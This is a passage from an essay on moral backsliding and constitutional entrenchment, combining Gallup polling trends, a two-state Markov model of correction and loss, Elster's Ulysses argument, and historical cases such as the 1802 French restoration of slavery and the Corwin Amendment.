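| 2001–2004 | "Homosexual behavior" | 40, 38, 44, 42 |
| 2005 | "Gay or lesbian relations" (half the sample) | 45 |
| 2006–2008 | "Homosexual relations" | 44, 47, 48 |
| 2009–2022 | "Gay or lesbian relations" | 49, 52, 56, 54, 59, 58, 63, 60, 63, 67, 63, 66, 69, 71 |
| 2023–2026 | "Gay or lesbian relations" | 64, 64, 64, 62 |

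In May 2026, 62 per cent called such relations morally acceptable and 33 per cent called them morally wrong. Changes in the question's wording make the early figures harder to compare, but the wording has been the same since 2009, so it cannot explain the recent fall.

Chance might explain some of the decline. Gallup asked about 750 people in 2026, with a margin of error of 5 points, so the two-point drop since 2025 is too small to show a real change by itself. Measuring from the 2022 peak also exaggerates the fall if that year's sample was unusually accepting. Averages are more reliable, and they fell from about 67 per cent in the four surveys up to 2022 to 63.5 per cent in the four since then. If the same margin applies to every year, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a real but modest decline is most likely. Support for legal same-sex marriage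 has followed a similar pattern, rising from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then falling to 65 per cent now.

Republicans account for most of the change. Acceptance among them has fallen 21 points since 2022, to 35 per cent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). It has fallen 8 points among independents and has barely changed among Democrats. Gallup notes that conservative leaders have pushed back against diversity programmes over the same period, which fits Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on leaders. In a *Précis* of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) adds that tribal thinking turns political disputes into emergencies in which ordinary moral constraints no longer apply. Gallup did not ask whether respondents felt threatened, so the poll can't show that fear was the cause.

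Acceptance rose during two periods of hardship, which counts against a simple version of the theory. It rose from 49 to 56 per cent between 2009 and 2011, after a financial crisis, and from 63 to 71 per cent between 2019 and 2022, during a pandemic. The pandemic also brought a danger of infection, which according to the theory should set off exclusion. Buchanan and Powell could answer that few Americans blamed gay people for either crisis. But in that case we can predict very little from hardship without also knowing whom people will blame for it.

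Americans have also become stricter about practices with no obvious connection to any out-group. Since 2022, the share who find gambling morally acceptable has dropped from 70 to 57 per cent, and the share who accept birth control from 92 to 83, according to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues*. The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations may therefore partly reflect a general turn towards stricter moral judgement, which a theory about out-groups does not explain.

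If accepting same-sex relations was a correction, the decline in acceptance is backsliding. Respondents who changed their minds would presumably call their own change a correction, as the French deputies of 1802 did.

### The weakness of the case for decline

Such cases do not show that societies are getting morally worse overall, and Sauer argues that the case for general decline is weak. Critics of modern life often complain that economic growth has slowed, though the economy is still growing, and they compare the present with a past that never existed. Nostalgic accounts of American equality in the 1960s, for example, leave out the footmen who stood behind guests' chairs at dinner. He also thinks that people are bad at noticing progress, because disasters happen suddenly and make the news, while improvements such as the fall in extreme poverty are gradual.

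Moral standards can also rise faster than conduct improves. Sauer cites experiments by Levari and colleagues in which participants judged hundreds of faces or acts. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to call milder ones threatening. People who become more sensitive to injustice could similarly come to think it is increasing while it declines. But the effect was confined to borderline cases, and people do not need heightened sensitivity to see that waterboarding a prisoner is worse than questioning him.

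Many of the claims Sauer rebuts, such as those about economic stagnation or rising mental illness, have little to do with abandoning a moral commitment. He doesn't directly address the Gallup series, but he remarks that even the most ardent declinists do not dispute the growth of tolerance and concern for minorities. Three years later that remark needs a small qualification, but acceptance of same-sex relations is still 22 points higher than in 2001. Sauer expects episodes of decline and reaction, and claims only that social change tends towards improvement overall.

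If that claim is right, there is a reason to think that good revisions outnumber bad ones, which the fallibilist argument for revisability did not provide. The claim is less helpful for working out how to protect any particular commitment.

### Whether openness is a cause

A society can give up a moral commitment only if somebody is able to change it, so in that sense revisability always permits regression. Kutz makes the stronger claim that democracy is "both fertile and toxic", because responding to public feeling makes democracies good at adopting humane rules but also puts those rules at risk. On his account, small professional groups such as military interrogators keep such rules best, but a frightened public, and politicians who invoke the public interest, can override them.

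His own polling figures are hard to reconcile with this. Two-thirds of the public rejected torture in the autumn of 2001, and officials built the programme in secret, so more openness at that stage might have stopped them. Openness more plausibly helped to cause a different regression, the decline in Republican acceptance of same-sex relations, since political leaders argued for their views in public and many of their supporters seem to have adopted them.

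But closed societies regress too. In the Third Reich, a manual instructed schoolteachers to teach children the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Buchanan and Powell present this as a deliberate attempt to disable one of the ideas that help people include outsiders. The Nazi government had closed German society to criticism but could still revise what Germans were taught, which shows that a dictatorship can be closed to argument and still be very open to moral change from above.

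According to Buchanan and Powell, a manipulator needs a motive, a means of reaching people and an audience that defers to authority. Elections and a free press can supply the motive and the means, but a dictator has both too, and no one can publicly answer him. Regression can therefore happen without openness, and the years of rising acceptance show that openness doesn't always lead to regression. A handful of chosen examples can't show whether open societies regress more often than closed ones.

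The difference is clearer in how the two practices ended. Americans learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2004, the Bush administration shut down the torture programme in 2007, and Obama banned torture in 2009. Nazi schooling ended only when Germany lost the war. But the American correction was incomplete: by 2014, the only members of the military or the CIA who had faced criminal punishment for abusing prisoners were a few low-ranking soldiers at Abu Ghraib.

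## When making change harder helps: a worked model

Entrenching a rule makes it harder to abandon if it is right, but also harder to correct if it is wrong. A small model can illustrate when entrenchment is worthwhile, though all its rates are invented.

### The model

Suppose a society's commitment on one question, such as whether to allow slavery, is either right or wrong. In each period, say a year, the society corrects a wrong commitment with probability c and loses a right one with probability r. If p(t) is the probability that the commitment is right in period t, then:

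p(t + 1) = (1 − r) × p(t) + c × (1 − p(t))

The first term covers right commitments that survive, and the second covers wrong ones that the society corrects. In the long run the two kinds of change balance, so that r × p = c × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the long-run share of time that the society spends with the right commitment:

s = c / (c + r)

The path towards that share is:

p(t) = s + (p(0) − s) × (1 − c − r)^t

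The gap between the starting probability and s shrinks by the same proportion each period, so the starting point gradually stops mattering. The model is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, and Privault proves both results in a probability text. Political scientists also use Markov chains. For example, Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2014, Appendix 4.1) derive the long-run proportions of democracies and semi-democracies from the rates at which countries move between regimes.

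With c = 0.06 and r = 0.02, the society is right 75% of the time in the long run. On average, it stays right for 50 periods (1/r) and then wrong for about 17 (1/c).

Good revisions of a single commitment can outnumber bad ones by at most one, because after correcting the commitment, a society has to get it wrong again before it can make another correction. The case for revisability therefore depends on how long the commitment stays right and how long it stays wrong, rather than on good revisions outnumbering bad ones, as the fallibilist argument seemed to require.

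### Making every change harder

*Uniform* entrenchment slows change in both directions, while *selective* entrenchment slows it in only one. The table compares them. Its last two columns give the probability that the commitment is right after 20 periods, depending on how it began.

| | c | r | Long-run share right | Began right | Began wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrenchment | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
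| Both rates cut tenfold | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Only losses cut tenfold | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Only corrections cut tenfold | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Cutting both rates tenfold leaves the long-run share at 0.75, because the share depends only on the ratio between them, but the starting point now matters for much longer. After 20 periods, a commitment that began right is right with probability 0.96 instead of 0.80, and one that began wrong has become right with probability only 0.11 instead of 0.61. The average time a commitment stays wrong grows from 17 periods to 167. If a period is a year, several generations could live entirely under a wrong commitment, even though the long-run share is unchanged.

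This trade is good only if the present commitment is likely enough to be right. Our confidence that it is right, q, takes the place of p(0). Uniform entrenchment makes the gap between q and s fade more slowly, so it helps only if q is greater than s, which equals c / (c + r). If q is below s, entrenchment prolongs a disadvantage.

Comparing the possible gain and loss gives the same threshold. Over the whole future, entrenching a right commitment gives the society about 28 more periods of being right, while entrenching a wrong one gives it about 84 fewer. The loss is three times the gain, so entrenchment is worthwhile only if the commitment is at least three times as likely to be right as wrong, which means at least 75 per cent confidence.

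*Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment* (2019) derives a ratio of the same form for a different problem, in which voters face random proposals and support the ones that benefit them. The best threshold for passing a proposal is the average loss divided by the sum of the average gain and the average loss. A companion paper, *The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (2018), calculates how the threshold should change with the quality of proposals. If proposals are neutral on average, a bare majority is best. If the average proposal is half a standard deviation worse, the threshold should rise to 61 per cent, and if it is a full standard deviation worse, to about 71 per cent. The two-state model's result shifts in the same direction. If r rose to 0.06, the confidence needed for entrenchment would fall from 75 per cent to 50 per cent.

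The better a society is at correcting its errors, therefore, the surer it should be before it entrenches anything. Someone who knows only the two rates has a confidence of exactly s in any particular commitment, and so has no reason to entrench it. They need specific evidence that the commitment is better than the society's average.

Feeling sure isn't enough either. The test is how often commitments held with that much confidence turn out to be right. If certainty were enough, a French deputy in 1802 who felt sure that abolition had been a mistake would have passed.

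Uniform entrenchment does increase stability. The society changes its commitment about three times in 100 periods at the original rates, and about three times in 1,000 at the reduced rates. Cooter and Gilbert (2022), in *Public Law and Economics*, argue that stability has value because adjusting to any change of law is a burden. In their example, four voters gain 1 each from a new law and three lose 1 each, but everyone also loses 0.25 in adjusting to it. The majority still votes for the law, although its members gain 3 in total and the minority loses 3.75.

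Such costs are a decent reason not to keep changing the sales tax, but a very weak reason to keep slavery. Even for ordinary laws, Cooter and Gilbert do not conclude that more valuable stability always calls for deeper entrenchment. If adjusting costs the same for large and small changes, a society should change its law rarely but make the full change each time, whereas entrenchment tends to permit only small changes.

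### Making only losses harder

Cutting only the rate of loss works far better. It raises the long-run share to 0.97 and makes the commitment more likely to be right in every later period, whether it began right or wrong. Cutting only the rate of correction lowers the share to 0.23.

A law meant to prevent moral regression has to specify which changes count as regression, because it can't prohibit regression in general. It can make the abolition of slavery easy to adopt and hard to repeal, for example. One-way rules, which let a protection grow but not shrink, are meant to work this way. But the Corwin Amendment of 1861 would have protected slavery in much the same way. A society that specifies the wrong changes gets the result in the last row of the table instead of the third.

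So selective entrenchment also requires confidence, in this case about which direction is right. With these rates, it improves the expected long-run share if the chance of having named the right direction is above (0.75 − 0.23) / (0.97 − 0.23), or about 70 per cent. That is not much lower than the 75 per cent for uniform entrenchment, but the gain is much larger because it is permanent.

Constitutions can make change harder for some subjects than for others. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, favour making most provisions fairly easy to amend and entrenching a few more strongly. Ghana's constitution, which Cooter and Gilbert mention, makes human rights harder to amend than its other provisions. Such a tier hinders all changes to the provisions it covers, so it can also obstruct improvements to the rights it protects. Selective entrenchment helps only if the drafters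 choose commitments they have unusually good reason to trust.

A supermajority rule might also block bad proposals more often than good ones, if bad proposals are less likely to attract wide support. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, use a model in which voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. In this model, a larger lead is stronger evidence that the winning side is right. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and both sides are equally likely to be right before the vote, a side that wins by eight votes is about 96 per cent likely to be right.

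By that reasoning, the Legislative Body's 148-vote margin in 1802 should mean that restoring slavery was almost certainly right. But the deputies did not judge independently, and they probably did worse than chance. A two-thirds requirement would not have stopped them, since the Tribunate approved the bill by exactly two-thirds and the Legislative Body by 77 per cent.

### Losing the ability to correct

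In the model so far, the society can always recover. Suppose instead that in each period it has a 0.5 per cent chance of entering a state that permanently ends correction. After that, it can still lose right commitments but can no longer correct wrong ones. A permanent dictatorship would be one example, and a permanent lock-in of values through AI might be another.

The chance of avoiding this state for 200 periods is 0.995^200, or about 0.37. If the risk of entering it never goes away, the long-run share of time spent being right drops to zero, however good the other two rates are.

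It may seem obvious that a society should deal with this danger before anything else, but the arithmetic is less one-sided. Take a commitment that begins right, with the original c and r. The probability that it is right after 200 periods is:

- 0.36 if the society does nothing;
- 0.70 if it cuts the danger of losing correction tenfold, to 0.05 per cent per period;
- 0.84 if it cuts the rate of loss tenfold instead, and that protection continues to work after correction has ended;
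- 0.47 if it cuts the rate of loss tenfold, but the protection fails when correction ends.

The case for protecting the means of correction first therefore depends largely on whether other protections can survive without them, and most probably can't. A constitutional right does little without courts that can enforce it and people who are free to complain when the government ignores it. France's constitutional ban on colonial slavery, for example, disappeared when Bonaparte replaced the constitution. Landau and Dixon note in *Constraining Constitutional Change* that would-be autocrats often use constitutional procedures to remove democratic checks. A society that entrenches its rights but leaves those checks easy to abolish is likely to end up closer to 0.47 than to 0.84.

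Over horizons longer than about 400 periods, cutting the danger is the better choice even if the other protections survive, because a low rate of loss only delays the decline when losses can't be recovered.

A second argument is that free speech, fair elections and independent courts help correct errors on every subject. People who disagree about Prohibition or prisons can all want to keep these ways of finding out who is right. They need much less agreement to protect them than to entrench an answer to either question.

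The argument supports protecting people's ability to criticise and replace their institutions, including the electoral rules. It doesn't justify entrenching every institution that is said to serve correction. A constitution can entrench an unfair voting system along with the right to vote, and then the protection itself lowers c.

### Where the assumptions break down

Nobody knows c and r for any real commitment, and there is little historical evidence for estimating them. Counting from the Code noir in 1685, for example, French law allowed slavery in the colonies for a total of 155 years, with two corrections, and banned it for 186 years, with one loss. That gives a c of about 0.013 per year, an r of about 0.005 and a long-run share of 0.71. But if Bonaparte's bill had failed, the estimate of r would be zero and the share would be 1. An estimate that depends on a single vote is unreliable,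 and there is no reason to expect eighteenth-century rates to hold in the twenty-first.

The people who have to decide on entrenchment also disagree about which state is right. Goodin and List point out that an ordinary supermajority rule favours whichever option counts as the default, and that someone has to justify the choice of default. They explore a symmetrical rule, under which either side needs the same large majority, but it often produces no decision. A deadlock over slavery would hardly be neutral, because people would still be either enslaved or free while it lasted.

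Entrenchment can also change the model's rates in unintended ways. *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson 2013) shows formally that rules which make laws harder to pass also make them harder to repeal. A faction that briefly has enough power is then more likely to push through an extreme policy, because it has less reason to fear that its opponents will undo it. A measure meant to lower r could therefore raise it while such a faction holds power.

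Pressure can also build against an entrenched rule. In *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, Gilbert (2017) argues that when opinion moves steadily in one direction, an entrenched law keeps changing but never catches up, because a change has to be smaller when it must satisfy more people. One of his examples is the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids American states to deny the vote because of race. The Senate voted 35 to 11 for a version that also protected the right to hold office, but only a milder text passed both chambers. The two-state model leaves out this lag because it treats every correction as complete.

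Gilbert thinks a constitution full of such lagging provisions may collapse. He cites France's Fourth Republic, which spent four years on constitutional reform, achieved little by 1954 and fell during the Algerian crisis of 1958. One complicated case can't establish the theory, but he also reports research finding that constitutions tend to be short-lived when they are either very easy or very hard to amend. This suggests that deeper entrenchment does not always give longer protection.

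Having only two states may also hide things. In *Democratic Transitions*, Epstein, Bates and colleagues re-examined an influential study that had sorted countries into democracies and non-democracies and found transitions to democracy unpredictable. When they added partial democracies as a third group, the older theory that richer countries are more likely to be democratic held up well. A moral commitment can also be partly right. For example, the French abolition of 1848 freed the slaves but paid only their owners.

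Finally, the model assumes constant rates, but errors probably come in clusters. *Dynamics of Political Systems* (Buchheim and Ulbricht, 2016) theorizes that a regime becomes less likely to fall as it matures, so long calm periods alternate with rapid runs of revolts, counter-revolts and reforms. *Radical Constitutional Change* (Prakash and Sunstein, 2025) describes a similar pattern in American law, where people have at certain defining points discarded apparently settled principles as mistaken or even illegitimate.

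Clustering can make losses much more damaging without changing their average rate. A society with ten right commitments and an r of 0.02 loses one every five periods on average. It will practically never lose all ten at once if the losses are independent, but if the ten are always lost together, the chance of losing them all is 2 per cent in every period. If one of them is a free press, the society may also lose the means of restoring the other nine.

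## Whether a society may bind its future self

In the two-state model, entrenchment was simply a lower rate of change. Constitution-makers have several ways of lowering it, and most now use at least one. According to González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, at least 183 countries have adopted bills of rights that are harder to change than ordinary law. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay from the 1990s, surveys the main devices:

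| Device | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time between proposal and adoption | In Norway, one parliament proposes an amendment and a later one votes on it |
| Repeated votes | More than one approval | Sweden requires two successive parliaments to agree |
| Supermajority | More than half the votes | Three-fifths in the Czech Republic; unanimity in Poland before 1791 |
| Referendum | Approval by the voters | France requires one unless three-fifths of parliament agrees |
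| Different thresholds | More agreement for some clauses than for others | Canada requires unanimity to change the amending procedure itself, but less for most provisions |
| Expiry or review date | A fresh decision at a fixed time | Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 called for a review every seven years |

Most of these devices make a rule harder to change, but an expiry date, as in Williams's sunset clauses, makes it harder to keep. The strictest devices are clauses that no amendment may alter. Suteu, in *Eternity and the constitution*, considers these clauses permanently in tension with democracy.

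Delays and supermajorities guard against different dangers. A delay gives a sudden panic time to pass, but only a higher voting threshold can stop a majority with a settled interest or a lasting hatred. The French slavery law of 1802 passed in three days. A year's delay would have brought the deputies news from Saint-Domingue, where war and yellow fever were destroying the army, but it would not have made the planters want slavery any less.

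A supermajority requirement does little to bind a legislature if a simple majority can change it. After communism, a Polish law required a two-thirds vote of parliament to overrule the constitutional court, but a simple majority could change that law, so Elster calls the requirement essentially fictitious. A supermajority requirement also does little when one party can meet it alone, as Hungary's governing party could after 2010.

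### The argument from Ulysses

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, stop their own ears with wax and ignore any later order to release him. Elster made the story famous among political theorists with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a study of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices now because one expects to choose badly later. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

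1. A person can judge now which of two later actions would be better.
2. The person can predict that, when the time comes, they will choose the worse one.
3. Willpower will not be enough to prevent this.
4. The person can act now to make the worse choice impossible, costlier or slower.
5. The earlier judgement is the sounder one, and it is the person's own.
6. So it is rational for the person to bind themselves.

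The political version replaces the person with a society and the rope with a constitution.

Passion is the obvious reason for premise 2, but people can also abandon a plan while calm. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a benefit t years away feels worth 1/(1 + kt) of its value. With k = 1, someone choosing between 100 in five years and 150 in six values them today at about 17 and 21, and plans to wait. Five years later the choice is between 100 now and 150 in a year, which feels like 75, so the person takes the 100. Elster suggests that Congress may put off balancing the budget for this reason. A legislature could likewise postpone a costly moral reform, even if its members sincerely favoured it.

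A third reason is that people cannot make a believable promise if they will later gain by breaking it. In 1801 Bonaparte promised the people of Saint-Domingue that nobody would take their freedom. No institution could hold him to his word, and the people were right not to rely on it.

Verbeek (2007) traces premise 3 to Elster's view that what people prefer is whatever they choose when they have the choice. On that view, nobody can choose against their preference at the time, so Ulysses has to be tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. The argument needs only the weaker claim that willpower often fails.

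Elster's examples for premise 4 include a Denver clinic where people addicted to cocaine could leave a letter incriminating themselves, which the clinic would mail if a random test found the drug. One doctor addressed his to the state medical board. Christmas savings clubs were gentler and only refused withdrawals until late November. Constitutions are usually more like the savings clubs, since they slow a decision down without ruling it out.

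Apart from a few international bodies, nobody outside a society can hold it to its commitments, and its members can always act unconstitutionally. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it safer to make lawful change easy. He compared the French to lunatics whom one should avoid tying up, in case the restraint enraged them.

Stephen Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people's lives today. As Kis (2009) explains Holmes's answer in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, a group cannot decide anything together until it has settled how to decide. If the procedure were open to challenge at every vote, the losers could always demand a different one. Constitution-makers who entrench the procedure therefore give later generations the ability to make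 collective decisions, which they would otherwise lack. This argument does not assume that those generations will become irrational.

This is a good argument for protecting elections and the rules of debate. It gives much less support to entrenching a ban on slavery or alcohol, because a legislature can function well while people argue about either.

### Whether a society is enough like Ulysses

Premise 5 causes the most trouble when the argument moves from a person to a society. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's sailors know because Ulysses has warned them about the song. In politics, people usually disagree about whose judgment is impaired. For example, many deputies in 1802 thought the Convention of 1794 had got carried away.

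The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues against constitutional precommitment on the ground that people in a society disagree about justice in good faith, even when everyone is calm. Their situation therefore differs from that of Ulysses, who is one man whose judgement is about to fail. If one majority entrenches a rule and a later majority opposes it, only the number of people holding each view has changed, so nobody is entitled to call the first majority the society's true self and the second its weakness of will.

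Kis also sets out other objections from Waldron. One is that panics are short, so a delay would deal with them and leave majority rule intact. Another is that Ulysses's crew had exact instructions, whereas judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract principles, and so impose their own judgement on everyone else. Waldron also denies that settling on a voting procedure, as Holmes recommends, is precommitment, because the procedure is not meant to exclude any particular decision.

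The philosopher Wil Waluchow still finds "considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor", but Kis has the more developed reply. He grants that people disagree and that both citizens and officials care about justice, but argues that representatives have to win elections, and some voters will be badly informed about the lives of people unlike themselves. A well-meaning party may go along with such voters on minority rights because it believes losing the election would do more harm. Judges who face no election lack that incentive, and one person can bring a case without belonging to a powerful group. So a society can have a reason to limit its legislature even if nobody in it expects to go mad.

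Kis answers the worry about judges' independence by saying that citizens can control officials after they act instead of instructing them beforehand. Voters can remove representatives, and a broad and lasting coalition can overrule a court by amending the constitution. He says amendment should be difficult, but not so difficult that such a coalition cannot succeed, so his defence covers only moderate entrenchment.

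This answers Waldron's point about disagreement, but it loses what made the Ulysses story appealing, which is that Ulysses chose to be tied up. Kis relies instead on the claim that one procedure makes fewer mistakes than another, and that claim can be false. In 1857 the justices of the US Supreme Court did not face election, and they still held in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens.

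Waldron also denies that a popular vote can make a constraint democratic. If the people voted for a dictatorship, there might be a democratic reason to let them have it, but it would still be a dictatorship. González-Ricoy accepts this for political rights such as the right to vote, which are democratic because of their content. But he argues that rights with no direct connection to the form of government, such as privacy, can become democratic through the way people adopt them.

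Elster had described regular elections as a way for voters to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness, but he later admitted that no electorate had ever bound itself in this way. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves ..." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view he had helped to popularise. He points out that even Ulysses, his model for self-binding, also constrained others by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

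Elster gives persuasive examples of constitution-makers binding others rather than themselves. After Louis XVI massed troops around the French assembly in 1789, the assembly used the constitution of 1791 to forbid him to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of it without its consent. Or suppose that 51 per cent of a constitutional convention want strong property rights but expect to lose their majority once poorer people can vote. They can use that majority to require 67 per cent for any change. But self-binding does happen, and Elster counts Hungary's constitution-makers of 1989–90 as a case, because they created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

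Binding others is not always wrong. A ban on slavery binds slaveholders and doesn't require their consent. But if Elster is right, people who want to entrench such a ban have to defend it by what it does for those it protects, not by claiming that the people it restrains have restrained themselves.

### Jefferson and Madison on later generations

Even real self-binding lasts only as long as the people who agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not burden those who come after. Using a French mortality table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that half the people aged 21 or over at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, he argued, most of those who could have agreed to a law are dead, and enforcing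 it is "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson's number depends on the death rate. If everyone lived to 81 and the population were steady, half of all adults would die within 30 years, so his reasoning would now allow a longer term.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that a new generation can repeal what it dislikes. He replied that repeal would be equivalent to expiry only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so a law that lasts until it is repealed can stay in force after it has lost majority support.

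In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison divides public acts into constitutions, laws that create lasting obligations such as debts, and ordinary laws. He argues that a constitution with a fixed expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk a period with no government. Some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as repelling an invasion, so it is fair for those generations to help repay them. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over the replacements.

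He also applied Jefferson's point about repeal to renewal. If factions and procedure make it hard to repeal a bad law, they make it just as hard to renew a good one, so a law can expire even though most people want it.

Madison's own solution was *tacit assent*, the idea that people accept existing laws if they do not object. He argued that Jefferson needed it too, because people who come of age have never agreed to let the majority decide, and without tacit assent even majority rule would not bind them. This seems right, but silence is poor evidence of consent when the law prevents people from objecting.

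Neither man's rule reliably favours good laws over bad ones. Under Jefferson's rule, the Code noir of 1685 would have lapsed in 1704 and the French abolition of 1794 in 1813. But slaveholders had far more influence over legislatures than enslaved people did, so they would have found it easier to renew the laws they wanted. Madison ended by saying he would be glad to see Jefferson's principle adopted to limit the burdens placed on later generations, though he had little hope of it.

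### How Americans entrenched slavery

The US Constitution already contained a rule with a time limit close to Jefferson's. Article I prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Article V allows amendments proposed by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratified by three-quarters of the states, but until 1808 it barred any amendment affecting that clause. South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on protection for the trade. Madison objected at the Convention that in twenty years the trade would do all the harm anyone could fear from it.

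The new government began work in March 1789, so the clause protected the slave trade from a federal ban for just under 19 years. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and ships landed tens of thousands of Africans there before the trade closed. The expiry date did matter, because Congress passed a ban in 1807, which Jefferson signed as president, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. But an expiry date can only limit how long a wrong lasts, and this one did not help the people whom traders brought in while the clause was in force.

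The Corwin Amendment would have permanently barred Congress from interfering with slavery in the states. By early 1861 seven states had announced that they were leaving the Union, and most of their members had left Congress. The House passed the amendment by 133 votes to 65, and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds required. In his first inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express and irrevocable", the second of which was a word Mill had used to describe abolition.

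This was precommitment for Elster's third reason. Republicans repeatedly promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, but slaveholders did not believe them. A constitutional amendment would have made the promise harder to break. The reasoning about credibility was sound, but the promise was to leave nearly four million people in slavery, and they had no say in it.

Slavery scarcely needed the extra protection. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states were slave states. An amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, so those 15 could have blocked abolition until the Union had 60 states, more than it has today. The three-quarters rule was not written specifically to protect slavery, but it was enough to put a constitutional ban out of reach in peacetime. The states did not ratify the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, until 1865, after the Confederacy had lost the war.

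### Whether higher thresholds protect minorities

People usually defend supermajority rules as a protection for minorities. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* credits the American framers with using them to preserve rights and promote the public interest. The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better.

He starts from Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only voting rule that responds to voters' preferences while treating all voters alike and both options alike. A supermajority rule favours whatever is already in force, and therefore the people who like it. It can protect some minorities, but only by disadvantaging others.

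McGann then imagines someone choosing a voting rule without knowing what they will want or what the law will be. Their main fear is a terrible outcome that they cannot find enough allies to overturn. Any coalition big enough to win under a high threshold would also win under a lower one, so raising the threshold can only add to the outcomes a person might be stuck with, and the worst of these can only stay the same or get worse. The lowest workable threshold is a bare majority, because below that two opposite proposals could both win.

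One of his examples has eight voters in three groups, with three at position *a*, three at *b* and two at *c*. Under majority rule five votes win, so any two groups can win together, and the group at *c* has as much bargaining power as either of the others. If the rule requires six votes, *a* and *b* can still win together, but neither can win with only *c*. The smallest group then loses all its influence, even though people might have adopted the rule to protect it.

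Majorities under majority rule are often unstable, because an excluded group can offer some members of the ruling coalition a better deal. McGann argues that this instability, which most theorists consider a defect, is what protects minorities. The losers can regroup and win later, so the winners have a reason not to treat them too badly. He points to countries such as the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark, which combine majority votes in parliament with proportional representation and are neither unstable nor especially harsh to minorities. But these countries are also rich and have strong traditions of compromise, so we can't tell from them whether the voting rule is responsible.

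The hard case is a minority that nobody wants as a partner. McGann's inequality still holds for it, but the worst outcome may be equally bad under both rules, in which case the guarantee is worth nothing. Suppose there are 100 voters and everyone outside the minority starts out against it. The table shows how many of them the minority has to win over:

| Size of minority | What it needs to do | Bare majority (51 votes) | Two-thirds (67 votes) |
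|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Keep a fair law | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | Repeal an unfair law | 11 | 27 |
| 10 | Keep a fair law | 40 | 24 |
| 10 | Repeal an unfair law | 41 | 57 |

A two-thirds rule fully protects a fair law for the minority of 40. It gives the minority of 10 some help, but 90 hostile voters can still pass any law they want. In both cases, the minority needs 16 more allies to repeal an unfair law than it would under simple majority rule. Whether the higher threshold is worth having therefore depends on whether the present law is fair, which is much the same as the break-even question in the two-state model.

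American history suggests that supermajority rules can prevent both backsliding and correction. In 2008 Californians voted by 52.3 per cent to ban same-sex marriage, months after the state's highest court had recognised a right to it. A two-thirds rule would have blocked the ban. But in the US Senate, southern members spent decades opposing civil rights bills with the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote by prolonging debate. Supporters first broke such a filibuster in 1964, with 71 votes when they needed 67. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, by the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt, distinguishes the Bill of Rights, which protects individual rights, from the filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights.

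McGann argues that an unpopular minority can trade its votes on other questions for support on one it cares about intensely. This works if the majority is fairly indifferent, but he concedes that when both sides consider the issue vital, there is probably no solution acceptable to both.

McGann's argument also works only for people who have votes to trade. Enslaved Americans had none in 1789 or 1861, and southern states took the vote away from most of their Black citizens around the end of the nineteenth century. Without votes, those citizens could not rejoin a majority when coalitions shifted. The argument therefore gives even firm supporters of majority rule a reason to entrench the right to vote.

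## Constitutional clauses that can never be amended

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments, however many people want them. Lawyers call these provisions unamendable clauses or eternity clauses. Delaware adopted one of the first in 1776. It barred amendments to several articles of the state constitution, including one that banned bringing enslaved people into the state for sale. In 1792 a convention replaced the whole constitution, and slavery stayed legal in Delaware until 1865.

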